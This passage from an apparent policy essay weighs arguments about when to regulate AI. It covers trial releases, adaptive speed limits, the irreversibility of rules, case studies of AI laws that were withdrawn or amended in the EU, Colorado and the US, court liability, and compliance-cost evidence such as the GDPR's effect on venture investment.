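Each assumption about learning is right for some harms. A developer can test in a laboratory whether a model will help someone write malicious software, but the effect of years of relying on AI on how schoolchildren learn will only show once many of them have relied on it. Acemoglu and Lensman use secondary schools as an example of where a change may be impossible to roll back. If they are right, schools are an especially hard case, because the widespread use needed to discover the harm would also make it permanent.

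A limited trial is one way to learn from use without exposing everybody. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) examine a model in which a developer can release its product to a small group before deciding whether to release it widely. In the model, the chance of learning something useful rises quickly with the first testers and then levels off. If a test with 10,000 people were certain to produce information, a test with 2,500 would have a 50% chance of doing so, given a typical curve of the kind they use.

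In their model, developers are more optimistic than the public about the risks, and the regulator can't tell how optimistic. This undermines the usual economic remedy of making companies pay for the harm they do. If a company has to pay only after harm occurs, an optimistic developer expects to pay very little and releases the product anyway. If it has to pay in advance, the right tax depends on what the developer privately believes, and the developer has a reason to misreport it. A company that couldn't afford to pay for a very large disaster has even less to fear from liability. These are problems for the view that existing law, which mostly applies after the harm, is enough.

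Guerreiro and colleagues propose a two-stage rule. The regulator first decides whether the product may go straight to the public or must go through a limited trial. After the trial, it either approves a wider release or orders the developer to withdraw the product. In their model, this rule achieves the best possible outcome even if the regulator doesn't know what the developer believes. They cite Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as a sign that such trials are realistic. That release shows that a company may choose to hold a trial, but not that companies will choose trials of the right size. In the model, companies include too many people in their trials because they ignore most of the harm to others.

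The two-stage rule works only if the regulator can reverse the first release. If it can't, the trial loses its purpose, and the regulator permits products whose expected benefits exceed their expected harms and forbids the rest. Waiting is valuable only if it brings information, and here nobody learns anything while a product is kept off the market. Irreversibility therefore doesn't raise the standard for release, although it does for Acemoglu and Lensman.

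Tewari concludes that greater uncertainty about future AI makes both waiting and small pilot projects more valuable to companies. A pilot is the better choice if what the company learns is worth more than the pilot costs. So a government that cites uncertainty as its reason for doing nothing should also explain why it isn't running trials.

### Speed limits

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines the two kinds of learning. In its model, a company decides, period by period, how far to scale up a technology by developing it further or deploying it more widely. The company learns about the dangers both as the technology grows and as time passes. It learns more if it scales up faster, but this commits it to a larger scale. Going slowly is safer but delays the benefits.

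One proposal is an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far a company may scale up a technology in each period. The regulator sets each cap by working out how quickly it would expand the technology if it were running it, given what it has learned so far. For example, it might allow a million users in the first year and five million in the second if no serious problem appears, but keep the cap at a million if one does. Below the cap, the company does as it likes and pays no tax.

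Koh and Sanguanmoo prove two theorems about this policy. The first concerns a regulator that knows less than the company and isn't sure whether the company cares less than the public about harm or stands to gain more from success. Whatever the company knows and whichever motive it has, the speed limit guarantees that the public does at least as well as it would if the regulator ran the technology itself, and no other policy can guarantee more.

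The proof's central idea is that the cap stops a company from going too fast but leaves it free to go slower. A company that goes slower than the cap must have learned something worrying or want to keep its own option to stop. Since the company is at least as keen to expand as the public is, whenever it chooses to slow down, the public benefits too. The regulator can therefore safely let the company use its private knowledge to go slower than the cap.

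Some policies look good at the start but later give the regulator a reason to change them, and a company that foresees this can adjust its behaviour to get a more favourable policy. The second theorem shows that, when the technology can take only a finite number of levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy that offers the first theorem's guarantee and never gives the regulator a reason to switch to a better one. This is a practical advantage because legislatures can rarely bind their successors.

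Both theorems assume that the company can never scale the technology back down, so once a million people use it, at least a million always will. This fits published model weights better than a chatbot that the company can switch off, and a regulator that made the same assumption about the chatbot would tend to set the cap too low. In the model, the regulator can freely revise its caps every period. Koh and Sanguanmoo's model therefore belongs in the third row of the table, where the technology is hard to undo and the rule is easy to change. Their result doesn't rebut the objection that real regulators would leave an outdated cap in place for years.

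Speed limits may also shrink the danger itself, because slower growth gives researchers time to develop safeguards and governments time to build institutions. Koh and Sanguanmoo mostly set this effect aside, but they show that the policy keeps its guarantees when the model includes it. They don't claim that governments need such limits yet. Writing in June 2026, they judge that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments was premature, because people had learned a lot from further scaling without significant harm. They also leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how anyone would enforce them.

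### Rivals and captured regulators

The models described so far assume one government, which wants what is best for its public, and no foreign developers. Both simplifications make rules look better than they may be in practice.

Suppose that, in the worked example, foreign developers would cause half of the harm whatever the legislature did. The rule still costs 20 but now prevents only 50, so the threshold doubles from 0.20 to 0.40, even if the legislature can undo either choice. Foreign rivals don't always weaken the case for a rule this much, since a country can regulate what foreign companies sell to its citizens. But a model that leaves out foreign developers can't show how much of the harm a national rule would prevent. Guerreiro and colleagues leave international competition to other researchers.

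They also name regulatory capture, in which dominant firms shape the rules in their own interest, as a significant risk that they don't model. A captured regulator might write a rule that costs more and prevents less, which would raise the threshold. It might also refuse to withdraw a useless rule that keeps competitors out, or refuse to pass a necessary one that would hurt the dominant firms. Capture can therefore make either choice harder to undo, so it shouldn't count only against regulation. It is a particular problem for the two-stage rule and the speed limit, because both require a regulator to judge the evidence repeatedly, often with the company's help.

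Competition between developers is the subject of a model by Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*. Developers race towards a large prize, and each can either follow safety procedures or ignore them. Ignoring them makes a developer *s* times as fast but brings a risk of a disaster that wipes out its gains. When the race is short, the outcome depends on that risk:

- If the risk is above 1 − 1/(3*s*), developers choose to be safe without a rule.
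- If it is between 1 − 1/*s* and 1 − 1/(3*s*), all of them would be better off if everyone were safe, but competition pushes them to cut corners. A rule helps.
- If it is below 1 − 1/*s*, the gains from speed outweigh the danger, and a rule makes things worse.

In Han and colleagues' model, when developers can go one and a half times as fast by cutting corners, a rule helps if the risk of disaster is between 33% and 78%. These figures don't describe real dangers to the public, because the model measures welfare by the average payoff of the competitors. The results are similar when the competitors share the damage from a disaster. If the model also counted bystanders' losses, rules would help at much lower levels of risk. The model does show that a race isn't in itself a reason to regulate. Someone who wants a rule still has to argue that developers would take risks that are bad for them collectively,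 or bad for everyone else.

### When delay multiplies the cost

In the worked example, each period without a rule does the same amount of harm. Other harms grow the longer a rule is delayed. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, compare AI with financial markets, epidemics and other systems in which many parts affect one another, so a small failure can spread. They argue that when a risk spreads this way, the downsides of delay are often multiplicative, while those of acting early are often additive.

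Suppose a rule costs 20 a month, and the harm it would prevent starts at 1 in the first month and doubles every month. After six months, the rule would have cost 120 and the harm would total 63. After eight months the totals would be 160 and 255, and after a year they would be 240 and 4,095. A government that judged by the first six months would wrongly conclude that it could safely wait.

Growth of this kind can also make it less worthwhile to wait for more information. Kolt and colleagues point out that lockdowns and border closures do the most good at the start of a pandemic, when governments know least, and may achieve little once the disease is widespread. The same could be true of a failure that spreads between AI systems connected to critical infrastructure. Kolt and colleagues therefore advise regulators to act on incomplete evidence in such cases, for instance by tightening a safety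 standard based on a test's interim results instead of waiting for the final report.

Their argument is strong for harms that spread like this, but they don't measure how common such harms are in AI. They say much depends on how closely AI systems are connected to one another and to everything else, which they leave to future research. A biased hiring tool used by one employer is a serious matter for the applicants it rejects, but the harm doesn't double every month. The losses from early action can also compound. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the new technology makes the economy grow faster, so the output lost by delaying it grows over time.

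Kolt and colleagues see their argument as a way to improve the precautionary principle. This legal doctrine, which governments use in environmental and health policy, supports action against a possible harm before anyone has proved it will happen. It often requires people to show that a risky activity is safe before they begin it. Critics say the principle gives up the benefits of new technology without weighing them against the risks.

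Cass Sunstein, the principle's best-known critic, makes a more fundamental objection. He argues that the strong form of the principle forbids any step that might cause serious harm. Regulating can also cause serious harm, for example by delaying a medicine, so the principle forbids both the technology and the rule against it. In his view, people find it helpful only because they consider just one of the two risks. In the worked example, a legislature that followed the strong principle could not make either choice, since either might turn out to be a serious mistake. Sunstein does accept narrower versions for catastrophic and irreversible harms, where a government can have good reason to accept some loss to keep its options open.

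A narrower version still has to specify what counts as proof of safety. If a laboratory test can provide it, a developer can run the test and then release the product. If only widespread use can reveal the harm, as Gans assumes, no developer could prove that its product is safe before release, and requiring such proof would amount to a permanent ban. A government that wants proof in such cases has to allow some use to get it.

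## The argument that early rules harden into lasting mistakes

Whether a legislature should wait depends partly on which would be harder to undo, a mistaken rule or a mistaken delay. Two American legal scholars, Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, argue that it is the rule. They think lawmakers are far more likely to go wrong by acting rashly than by waiting too long, and that doing nothing about AI may be the best course. Their argument has five premises:

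1. When a technology is new, lawmakers know little about how it will develop or what harm it will do.
2. The rules they write in haste are therefore likely to get the details wrong.
3. Once a statute passes, companies and interest groups adapt to it, so it stays in place even if it is badly designed.
4. Large jurisdictions such as California and the EU spread their mistakes, because companies that sell there often follow the same rules everywhere.
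5. Courts can already deal with most of the harm AI does under existing liability law, and can adjust that law as they learn more.

They conclude that legislators should wait and leave AI to the courts, passing only narrow and temporary statutes for problems that courts cannot solve.

According to Dickinson and Frazier, a new statute changes what companies expect and how they do business, and the work of complying with it creates groups that want to keep it. Suppose a state requires yearly audits of AI hiring tools. New firms open to carry out the audits, and large employers hire staff to deal with them. Even if the audits find nothing useful, the audit firms will oppose repeal, and the large employers may not mind a cost that their smaller rivals struggle to pay. *The Perils of Premature AI Regulation* (National Law Review, 2025) makes a similar argument and adds that legislators want to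 protect their reputations, so they defend the laws they have passed.

The argument for waiting depends most on the claims that bad laws are hard to correct and that courts can cope in the meantime. There would be less reason to wait if legislators could easily correct mistakes made through ignorance within a year or two, or if courts left people without protection until a law passed. Dickinson and Frazier accept that expiry dates and compulsory reviews would make statutes easier to correct, but they doubt that legislators will adopt them, since voters reward visible action more than patient revision.

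### The historical examples

Dickinson and Frazier's main example from AI is the compute threshold. California's SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act both made some duties depend on how much computing a developer used to train a model, in order to reach only the largest models. Dickinson and Frazier object that many more models than the drafters intended have passed the threshold or soon will, so duties meant for exceptional cases will become normal. They add that compute may be a poor measure of danger.

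A fixed computing threshold can go out of date in two ways. As computing gets cheaper, it covers ordinary models that nobody meant to regulate. It also misses capable models as developers learn to do more with less computing. SB 1047, for example, would almost certainly have missed o1-mini. Raising the threshold would help with the first problem but make the second worse. The RAISE Act's revenue test also helps only with the first, because it exempts small companies from the heaviest duties even if their models are dangerous.

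Compute thresholds are good evidence that lawmakers struggle to get the details right when a technology is changing quickly, but not yet that such mistakes last. SB 1047 never became law and the RAISE Act has yet to take effect, so no company has had to comply with either. SB 1047 would also have let a state agency change the threshold starting in 2027, so its drafters had foreseen that it would become outdated.

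California's furniture rule is a better example of a mistake that lasted and spread. From 1975 the state required the foam in upholstered furniture to withstand a small open flame, and manufacturers passed the test by adding flame-retardant chemicals. Dickinson and Frazier point out that the rule in effect became a national standard, and that people understood the chemicals' possible damage to health only later. In 2013, after 38 years, California replaced the test with one that furniture can pass without the chemicals, but this did not remove them from sofas people already owned.

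But lawmakers would have gained nothing by waiting for the technology to mature, because sofas were not new in 1975. They failed to understand the chemicals, which manufacturers could use without first showing that they were safe. The same example could therefore support requiring companies to test new products before selling them. It is also weak evidence about statutes in particular, because a state agency wrote the original test and later replaced it. In 2020 Congress made California's corrected test the national standard, so a large state's corrections can spread as well as its mistakes.

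Dickinson and Frazier's third example is the environmental impact statement. Under the National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in 1970, American federal agencies must write one before they approve a major project that could significantly affect the environment. Dickinson and Frazier put the average cost at between $250,000 and $2 million. They quote the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, as finding little information on what these analyses cost or achieve. They use the example to warn that requiring audits and disclosures that nobody in government has the expertise to assess produces paperwork that merely looks like oversight.

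A lack of information about the requirement's benefits doesn't show that they are small, and the requirement may have lasted for half a century simply because it still has supporters. The warning about expertise is more useful, because the frontier laws in California and New York rely heavily on documents that developers write about themselves. A published safety framework does little good if no official can tell whether it is adequate. A legislature could solve that problem by paying for qualified staff, so the warning isn't necessarily a reason to have no law.

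All three examples are rules that Dickinson and Frazier think went wrong, so these examples can't show how often early rules go wrong. Showing that lawmakers act too early more often than too late would require counting the early rules that worked and the rules that came too late. The *UCLA Law Review* article on technological risks found that regulation usually lagged behind the technology, which suggests that acting too early has been the less common problem. Dickinson and Frazier themselves note that many of the hundreds of AI bills in the last session of Congress never got through their chambers.

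### AI rules that governments have already changed

Most AI-specific laws are only a few years old, but governments have already withdrawn or loosened several prominent measures. If mistaken rules are as hard to remove as Dickinson and Frazier say, those changes should have been difficult.

| Measure | Adopted | Withdrawn or loosened | How | Had the duties begun to apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| President Biden's executive order on AI | 30 October 2023 | 20 January 2025 | President Trump's signature | Yes |
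| The EU AI Act's high-risk duties | In force 1 August 2024, with the first of these duties due on 2 August 2026 | 27 July 2026 | An amending law | No |
| Colorado's AI Act | 17 May 2024, with duties due on 1 February 2026 | August 2025 (delay) and 14 May 2026 (replacement) | Two further statutes | No |
| Export controls on two families of Anthropic models | 12 June 2026 | 30 June 2026 | A decision by the Commerce Department | Yes |

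Biden's order had lasted less than fifteen months when Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. Revoking it caused little disruption for companies because it consisted mostly of instructions to federal agencies. Most of the disruption fell on the agencies, which had spent more than a year carrying out those instructions.

The export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models lasted eighteen days. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to the models. This applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. Anthropic responded by switching off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every customer, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos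 5*. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls after his department reassessed the risk of the models reaching the wrong people.

Lifting the controls was easy, but customers could not recover the time they had spent without the models. Mayer Brown also describes uncertainty among AI and cloud-computing companies. Withdrawing the letter didn't remove that uncertainty, because companies now know that the department can restrict a particular model almost overnight.

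#### The European Union

The EU amended its AI Act six days before the first duties for high-risk AI systems, used in areas such as recruitment, credit and policing, would have begun to apply. According to the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), technical standards and national authorities were behind schedule, which made compliance more burdensome than legislators had expected. Joerg Heidrich, an IT lawyer, says in The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity* that the original date was practically impossible to meet. The whole process took about eight months. The European Commission proposed the change in November 2025, and Parliament approved it in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*.

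The amendment gave stand-alone high-risk systems sixteen more months to comply, and AI built into products such as medical devices twelve more, but it left most of their duties in place. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real". If she is right, the Act is a partial example of a lasting mistake, since legislators found it easier to postpone the rules than to rewrite them.

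Some of the changes went further. The amendment removed machinery from the Act's direct scope, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. It also weakened a duty, in force since February 2025, for companies to ensure that staff who worked with AI understood it well enough. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that companies now need only take measures to support that understanding, and don't have to guarantee any particular level. The same amendment banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, so legislators were able to tighten the Act as well as loosen it.

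The delay may itself have effects that are hard to undo, because a high-risk system that reaches the market before its duties begin is exempt from them unless its design later changes significantly. In *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026), Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, gives the example of a hiring tool. If a company launches the tool before December 2027 and never substantially alters it, it may stay outside the Act indefinitely. Legal 500 confirms that the final text keeps this exemption, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The sixteen-month delay therefore gives companies a reason to launch high-risk systems early. How many systems stay exempt permanently depends on how often companies redesign them, and AI products tend to change quickly.

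#### Colorado

KUNC's *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law* (2026) reports that Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, had "reservations" about how the state's AI Act would affect innovation and competition when he signed it, and that five other leading Colorado Democrats later pressed the legislature to delay it. Attempts to amend the Act failed in the 2025 session, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). In August 2025, lawmakers still couldn't agree on its content and postponed it by about five months.

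In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the Act, claiming, among other things, that it violated free speech. The US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. According to Mondaq's *Colorado AI Law In Flux*, the state then agreed not to enforce the Act, or any replacement, until after the court had ruled on xAI's request to block it. Four days later, legislators introduced a replacement. The state Senate passed it 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Polis signed it less than two weeks after its introduction.

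The new law drops the duty to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination and no longer requires risk-management programmes or yearly impact assessments. Companies must tell people when an automated system materially influences an important decision about them. If the decision goes against someone, the company must explain the system's role within 30 days. On request, it must also offer to correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, to have a person review the decision.

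These duties begin on 1 January 2027, but enforcement may start much later. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) explains that xAI has 28 days to file its request once the attorney general adopts final rules, which he had not done by 26 October. Under the court's order, he can't take action over any violation that occurs before the court rules or within 14 days afterwards. Business groups have also asked him for more time to comply, as Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports.

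Companies that prepared early lost out. The old Act offered a legal defence to companies that followed a recognised risk-management framework and found and fixed their own violations. Jones Walker advises companies that built programmes to earn this defence to keep them as good practice, but the programmes no longer provide the defence. Consumers also lost out, since they will have waited more than two and a half years for weaker protections than the state first promised.

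### Why these reversals were possible

Governments can correct AI rules, sometimes within weeks. But Dickinson and Frazier's claim is about statutes, and two of the four measures were executive acts, which need no vote to undo. Trump's revocation of Biden's order is therefore no reason to expect Congress to repeal a bad AI law quickly.

The European and Colorado laws are statutes, but legislators changed them before most of the duties had begun. Few companies had reorganised around the rules, and nobody was earning a steady income from the audits or assessments they required. On Dickinson and Frazier's account, a statute should be easiest to change at this stage. Even so, Colorado took two years, with one failed session and a postponement, to replace a law that its governor had doubted from the start. An attempt to remove a rule that companies had followed for five or ten years would be a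 harder test of their claim.

The broad AI laws passed since 2024 are too recent for that test. The EU's earliest bans and California's frontier law remain in force, but this isn't evidence of lock-in, because legislators may still think the rules are good. The duty on staff training is a small counterexample, since the EU weakened it after it had applied for almost eighteen months.

The claim also leaves out who benefits from the rule. In both Europe and Colorado, companies that would have had to pay for compliance pressed for change. The people the rules were meant to protect, such as job applicants and borrowers, are numerous and scattered, and most don't know which systems will assess them. Soares cites an analysis by two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying. It found that 69% of the European Commission's meetings in 2025 were with business groups and 16% with non-governmental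 organisations. The two groups have an interest in the subject, and a count of meetings doesn't measure influence, but the count fits what happened to the high-risk duties.

Rules that impose costs on well-organised companies may therefore be easier to loosen than Dickinson and Frazier expect. Mistakes are more likely to last when a rule protects such companies from competition, as an expensive licence might. An article in National Law Review raises the same concern, and suggests that some supporters of state AI laws may want to keep smaller innovators out. So legislators who fear lasting mistakes have more reason to worry about rules that established companies would fight to keep than about rules the whole industry wants to repeal.

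These cases also come from a short period when political opinion had turned against AI rules. The law firm Goodwin links Colorado's repeal to the same concern about overregulation that lay behind the EU's delay and Trump's efforts to override state laws. Legislators might be much slower to loosen a mistaken rule when voters are frightened of AI.

Still, the gap between passing a law and applying it gave legislators in both places time to find and fix problems before most companies had to comply. Someone who fully accepts what Dickinson and Frazier say about lawmakers' ignorance could therefore favour a law with a distant start date over no law. In the meantime, though, people go unprotected and companies don't know which version of the law to prepare for.

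### Leaving AI to the courts

Waiting is easier to defend if the law already protects people. Dickinson and Frazier rely on the common law, the rules that judges in countries such as the United States develop case by case. Much of it governs who must pay when one person harms another. If a chatbot falsely accuses someone of a crime, a court can apply ordinary defamation law to the company that runs it. Dickinson and Frazier think the company should be liable if it designed the system defectively or kept publishing statements it knew to be false. If a self-driving car hits a pedestrian, a court can ask whether the design was defective, whether the warnings were adequate and whether a human operator was careless.

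Dickinson and Frazier argue that courts can apply standards such as "reasonable care" to new technology without first having to define AI, and that lawsuits uncover facts about how products fail that nobody could have predicted when writing a statute. They add that people sue to recover real losses, so the results depend less on what politicians want. They admit that courts can be slow and inconsistent, but prefer this to fixing the wrong rules in place.

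#### Acting after the harm

One objection to relying on courts is that they usually order a company to pay only after someone has been harmed. Dickinson and Frazier reply that slowness can be a virtue when the alternative is to lock in a mistake, and that courts work all year round while legislatures do not. This defends the pace at which courts develop the law, but it doesn't address the people who are hurt before a case begins. A better answer is that companies take more care in advance when they might have to pay damages. That works for a company that expects to be caught and can afford to pay, but Guerreiro and colleagues' model showed that it works badly for one that is too optimistic about its product, or whose product could do more damage than the company is worth.

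#### Proving the case

A person who sues must usually show that the company did something wrong and that this caused the harm. Both can be hard to show when even the developer can't explain why a system produced a particular result. Dickinson and Frazier reply that courts have tools for such cases. Under strict liability, someone injured by a manufacturing defect doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. Under a doctrine called *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a court can infer carelessness from an accident that wouldn't normally happen without it.

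These tools help the pedestrian, who knows what hit her, more than they help a job applicant rejected by a computer. The applicant may never learn that software ranked her last, and rejections are too common for a court to infer carelessness from one. Colorado's new law would help her because it requires the employer to tell her about the system and its role in the decision. She could then decide whether to sue under the state's existing anti-discrimination law. In this case the statute provides information that the courts need, so legislators don't have to choose between passing a statute and relying on the courts.

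Dickinson and Frazier also point out that the common law has long dealt with complex products such as medicines and aircraft. But courts have had a great deal of help from statutes. Since 1938, American law has required drug makers to show that new medicines are safe before selling them, and federal officials have certified aircraft since the 1920s. Lawsuits over drugs and crashes therefore usually concern products that regulators have already examined, so they can't show how well courts would manage alone.

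#### Losses that money cannot repair

Damages can't restore a life the way they can replace a wrecked car. Some harms also have no obvious plaintiff. If AI-generated falsehoods made millions of voters slightly less able to trust the news, each would have lost too little to sue over, and it would be hard to say which company was responsible. Insurance, which Dickinson and Frazier suggest as a way to spread losses, ensures that victims receive money, but that doesn't help when money is a poor substitute for what they lost.

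Dickinson and Frazier answer that the common law should remain the starting point, and that legislators can add targeted, temporary statutes where AI creates truly new risks that affect a whole system. This is a large concession, because the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois are aimed at mass-casualty or billion-dollar incidents, where paying compensation afterwards works worst. They could still object that those laws are too broad or last too long, but not simply that courts would do the job better.

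#### When judges make the mistakes

Judge-made law can harden too. Lower courts must follow higher courts' decisions, and companies and insurers plan around them. A company that sells the same product in fifty states may have to design it to satisfy the strictest court, so one state's judges can affect the whole country, much as California's furniture rule did. Dickinson and Frazier would reply that a judge decides only the case at hand and can rule differently in a later case if the facts differ, while a legislature sets a rule for every case at once. That makes a judge's mistake smaller at first, though not necessarily easier to correct later.

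They criticise the 1976 Copyright Act on related grounds. Its drafters tried to make it last by protecting works in any medium "now known or later developed", yet courts have struggled to apply it to AI. Judges deciding what counts as reasonable care in training a language model will be applying equally general words to the same unfamiliar technology, but they can refine that standard as they go, whereas they can't change the wording of a statute.

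Liability can also hold back innovation. National Law Review cites a study by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo of companies that supplied polymers for medical implants. When the suppliers' risk of being sued rose sharply, innovation in implants fell substantially. The article also cites research by Eric Helland and colleagues, who found that placing more liability on a manufacturer can make its distributors less careful. It uses both studies to argue that states aren't ready to regulate AI, but the studies are about liability, which Dickinson and Frazier would rely on. Congress passed a statute in 1998 to protect the implant suppliers from most of these lawsuits because courts had not corrected the problem quickly enough.

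## The arguments from lost benefits, compliance costs and competition with China

In 1998 Congress protected the suppliers of implant materials, but this came too late for patients who had already gone without a device because nobody had developed it. Opponents of AI rules similarly argue that caution can also do harm that no later law can repair. They add that complying with rules is expensive, that this expense gives large companies an advantage, and that restraint lets China take the lead in AI. These four arguments don't depend entirely on the claim that bad laws last, because even a short-lived rule can delay a product or cost a company money.

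### Lost benefits

If AI brings new medicines and faster economic growth, a rule that delays them does permanent harm to the people who needed them in the meantime, so legislators shouldn't assume that delay is the safe choice.

A Cato Institute paper on state AI laws divides the loss from regulation into two parts. In the short run, society pays to administer a rule and gives up some output. In the long run, it loses products that the rule discouraged people from developing. The long-run loss may be larger, but it is very hard to measure because nobody can list the products that would have been developed. The paper cites projections by Goldman Sachs and others that AI could raise world output by 2 to 10 percent within a few years, and calls them "incredibly bullish".

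Even if those projections are right, the loss from a rule is limited to the gains it delays, for as long as it delays them. Delaying a tenth of AI's uses for six months would lose a twentieth as much as delaying all of them for a year. Anyone who uses this argument against a particular rule therefore has to say which benefits the rule would delay, and for how long.

G20 ministers accepted the general principle in September 2026, when they undertook in the *Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* to consider "the opportunity cost of delayed or forgone adoption, among other factors" when evaluating rules. The *Principles* also say that people need to trust a technology before they adopt it widely. A rule that prevents a scandal could therefore speed up adoption.

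#### The comparison with drug approval

A drug regulator can err by approving a drug that harms people, or by delaying or rejecting one that would have helped them. Patients injured by a bad drug can be named and counted, but patients who die waiting for a good one rarely know what would have saved them. Officials who want to avoid blame therefore have a reason to be too cautious.

The history of American drug law contains both errors. In the early 1960s a federal official, Frances Kelsey, refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries. Congress then required manufacturers to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. The number of new drugs introduced each year fell by more than half, and the economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the new law had caused most of the fall. But his count doesn't measure how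 much patients lost, because some of the drugs that were never introduced would not have worked.

An invented example shows how the two errors trade off. Suppose an AI diagnostic tool would save 2,000 lives a year if it works, but has a 10% chance of a hidden fault that would kill 5,000 people before anyone noticed. A test that would find the fault saves 500 lives on average. Waiting for the result would lose 900 lives on average if the test took six months but 300 if it took two, so the test is worthwhile only if it is quick enough.

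Regulators can get faster. Abiri (2025), a law professor at Peking University, points out in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that the median time the US Food and Drug Administration took to review a new drug fell from 26.6 months before 1992 to about 9.9 months in the decade to 2022, while approvals rose. A 1992 law let the agency charge companies fees, which paid for more reviewers, and later laws continued the reforms. Abiri concludes that clear procedures and fixed timetables can reduce development time. His figures show that a well-funded regulator can work faster than a poorly funded one, but they leave out the years of trials before the review and don't show that companies would develop drugs more slowly without a regulator.

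The comparison also fits only rules that require approval before a product reaches the market. The American frontier laws don't require this. The Cato Institute paper describes Colorado's 2024 Act as prohibiting innovations until someone has demonstrated their safety, but that Act didn't require official approval either.

China has a closer equivalent to drug approval. Since 2023 it has required companies to undergo security assessments before offering many generative AI services to the public. Abiri reports that Baidu, one of China's largest technology companies, had to hold back its ERNIE Bot chatbot for about six months. He adds that most leading Chinese models later cleared the process within weeks, once companies knew what documents to submit. The first companies to go through a new approval system may therefore face much longer delays than later ones.

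### Compliance costs

Companies that operate across the United States have to find out what each state requires, document what they do and sometimes change their products. Critics of state laws argue that this work takes money and engineers away from better uses, and that the number of state rules makes the problem much worse. Nathan Leamer puts that number at about 1,200, but his figure includes bills as well as laws, and most bills fail.

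State legislators introduced more than 600 AI bills in 2024, and governors signed fewer than 100 of them, according to figures the Cato Institute paper cites from the consulting firm MultiState. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted about 100 measures that 38 states had adopted by the summer of 2025. Companies pay lawyers to follow even the bills that fail, but nobody has to comply with those bills.

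Many of the laws that pass also require little of AI companies. By May 2024, 28 states had passed laws to study AI. Eighteen had made it a crime to create sexual deepfakes of people without their consent, and 14 had laws on deepfakes in elections. The paper describes laws that regulate AI models themselves as the greatest threat, but it names only Colorado and Utah as having passed one. It is largely favorable to Utah's, which explains how existing law applies to AI and lets companies request relief from some rules while they test new products.

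It is too early to measure what the frontier laws cost, since only California's has taken effect. The best evidence on compliance costs comes from other industries. Abiri, who supports regulation, uses the Dodd-Frank Act, the US banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis, as an example of a rule that became a serious burden. He cites research estimating that it costs banks more than $50 billion a year. In a survey of small banks, 90% reported higher compliance costs, and many had stopped offering certain mortgages or credit lines. These figures leave out any benefit from a safer banking system, so they can't show whether the law was worth its cost.

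#### The GDPR and venture investment

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is a closer comparison. This EU law on personal data took effect in May 2018 and applies to digital companies of every size. In *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, first published as a working paper in 2018, Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman studied how the law affected investment in technology start-ups.

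The study compared the change in venture investment in the EU after May 2018 with the change in the United States over the same period. If deals had risen by 10% in the United States and fallen by 5% in the EU, for example, the estimated effect of the GDPR would be a reduction of 15 percentage points. The comparison removes the effect of anything that influenced both places equally, such as a worldwide fall in share prices.

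In the 2018 version, the number of weekly deals in the EU fell by 17.6% relative to the United States, and the average amount raised per deal fell by 39.6%. The later published version found that newer companies suffered more. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues estimated in 2022 that the GDPR had also led about a third of the apps on Google's app store to disappear, and that launches of new apps had fallen by half.

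The investment figures may overstate or understate the GDPR's effect. If an investor moves $1 million from a company in Berlin to one in Boston because of the GDPR, the gap between the two regions grows by $2 million, although Europe has lost only $1 million. But American companies with European customers also had to follow the GDPR, and if that reduced investment in them, the study understates the effect. The 2018 version also covered only the first few months of the GDPR, when investors may have been holding back until they understood the new rules.

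Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, accepts that rules such as the GDPR impose real costs, especially on small companies. But as Abiri summarises her research, she thinks Europe trails America in technology mainly because of its fragmented capital markets, punitive bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and inflexible labour laws. Her explanation accounts for the long-standing gap between the two economies better than for the 2018 results. Europe's capital markets were fragmented both before and after the GDPR, so they can't easily explain a sudden relative fall. The GDPR probably reduced investment in European start-ups, at least for a time, without being the main reason Europe has few large technology companies.

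#### Can rules help companies innovate?

Abiri makes the stronger claim that well-designed rules often speed up innovation. His best evidence is the "sandbox" run by Britain's financial regulator, which lets companies test new products on real customers under supervision. Companies that took part raised 15% more funding and were 50% more likely to raise capital at all. But a sandbox makes it easier to comply with existing rules, so while its success is a good reason to make rules flexible, it is only weak evidence that new duties would help companies.

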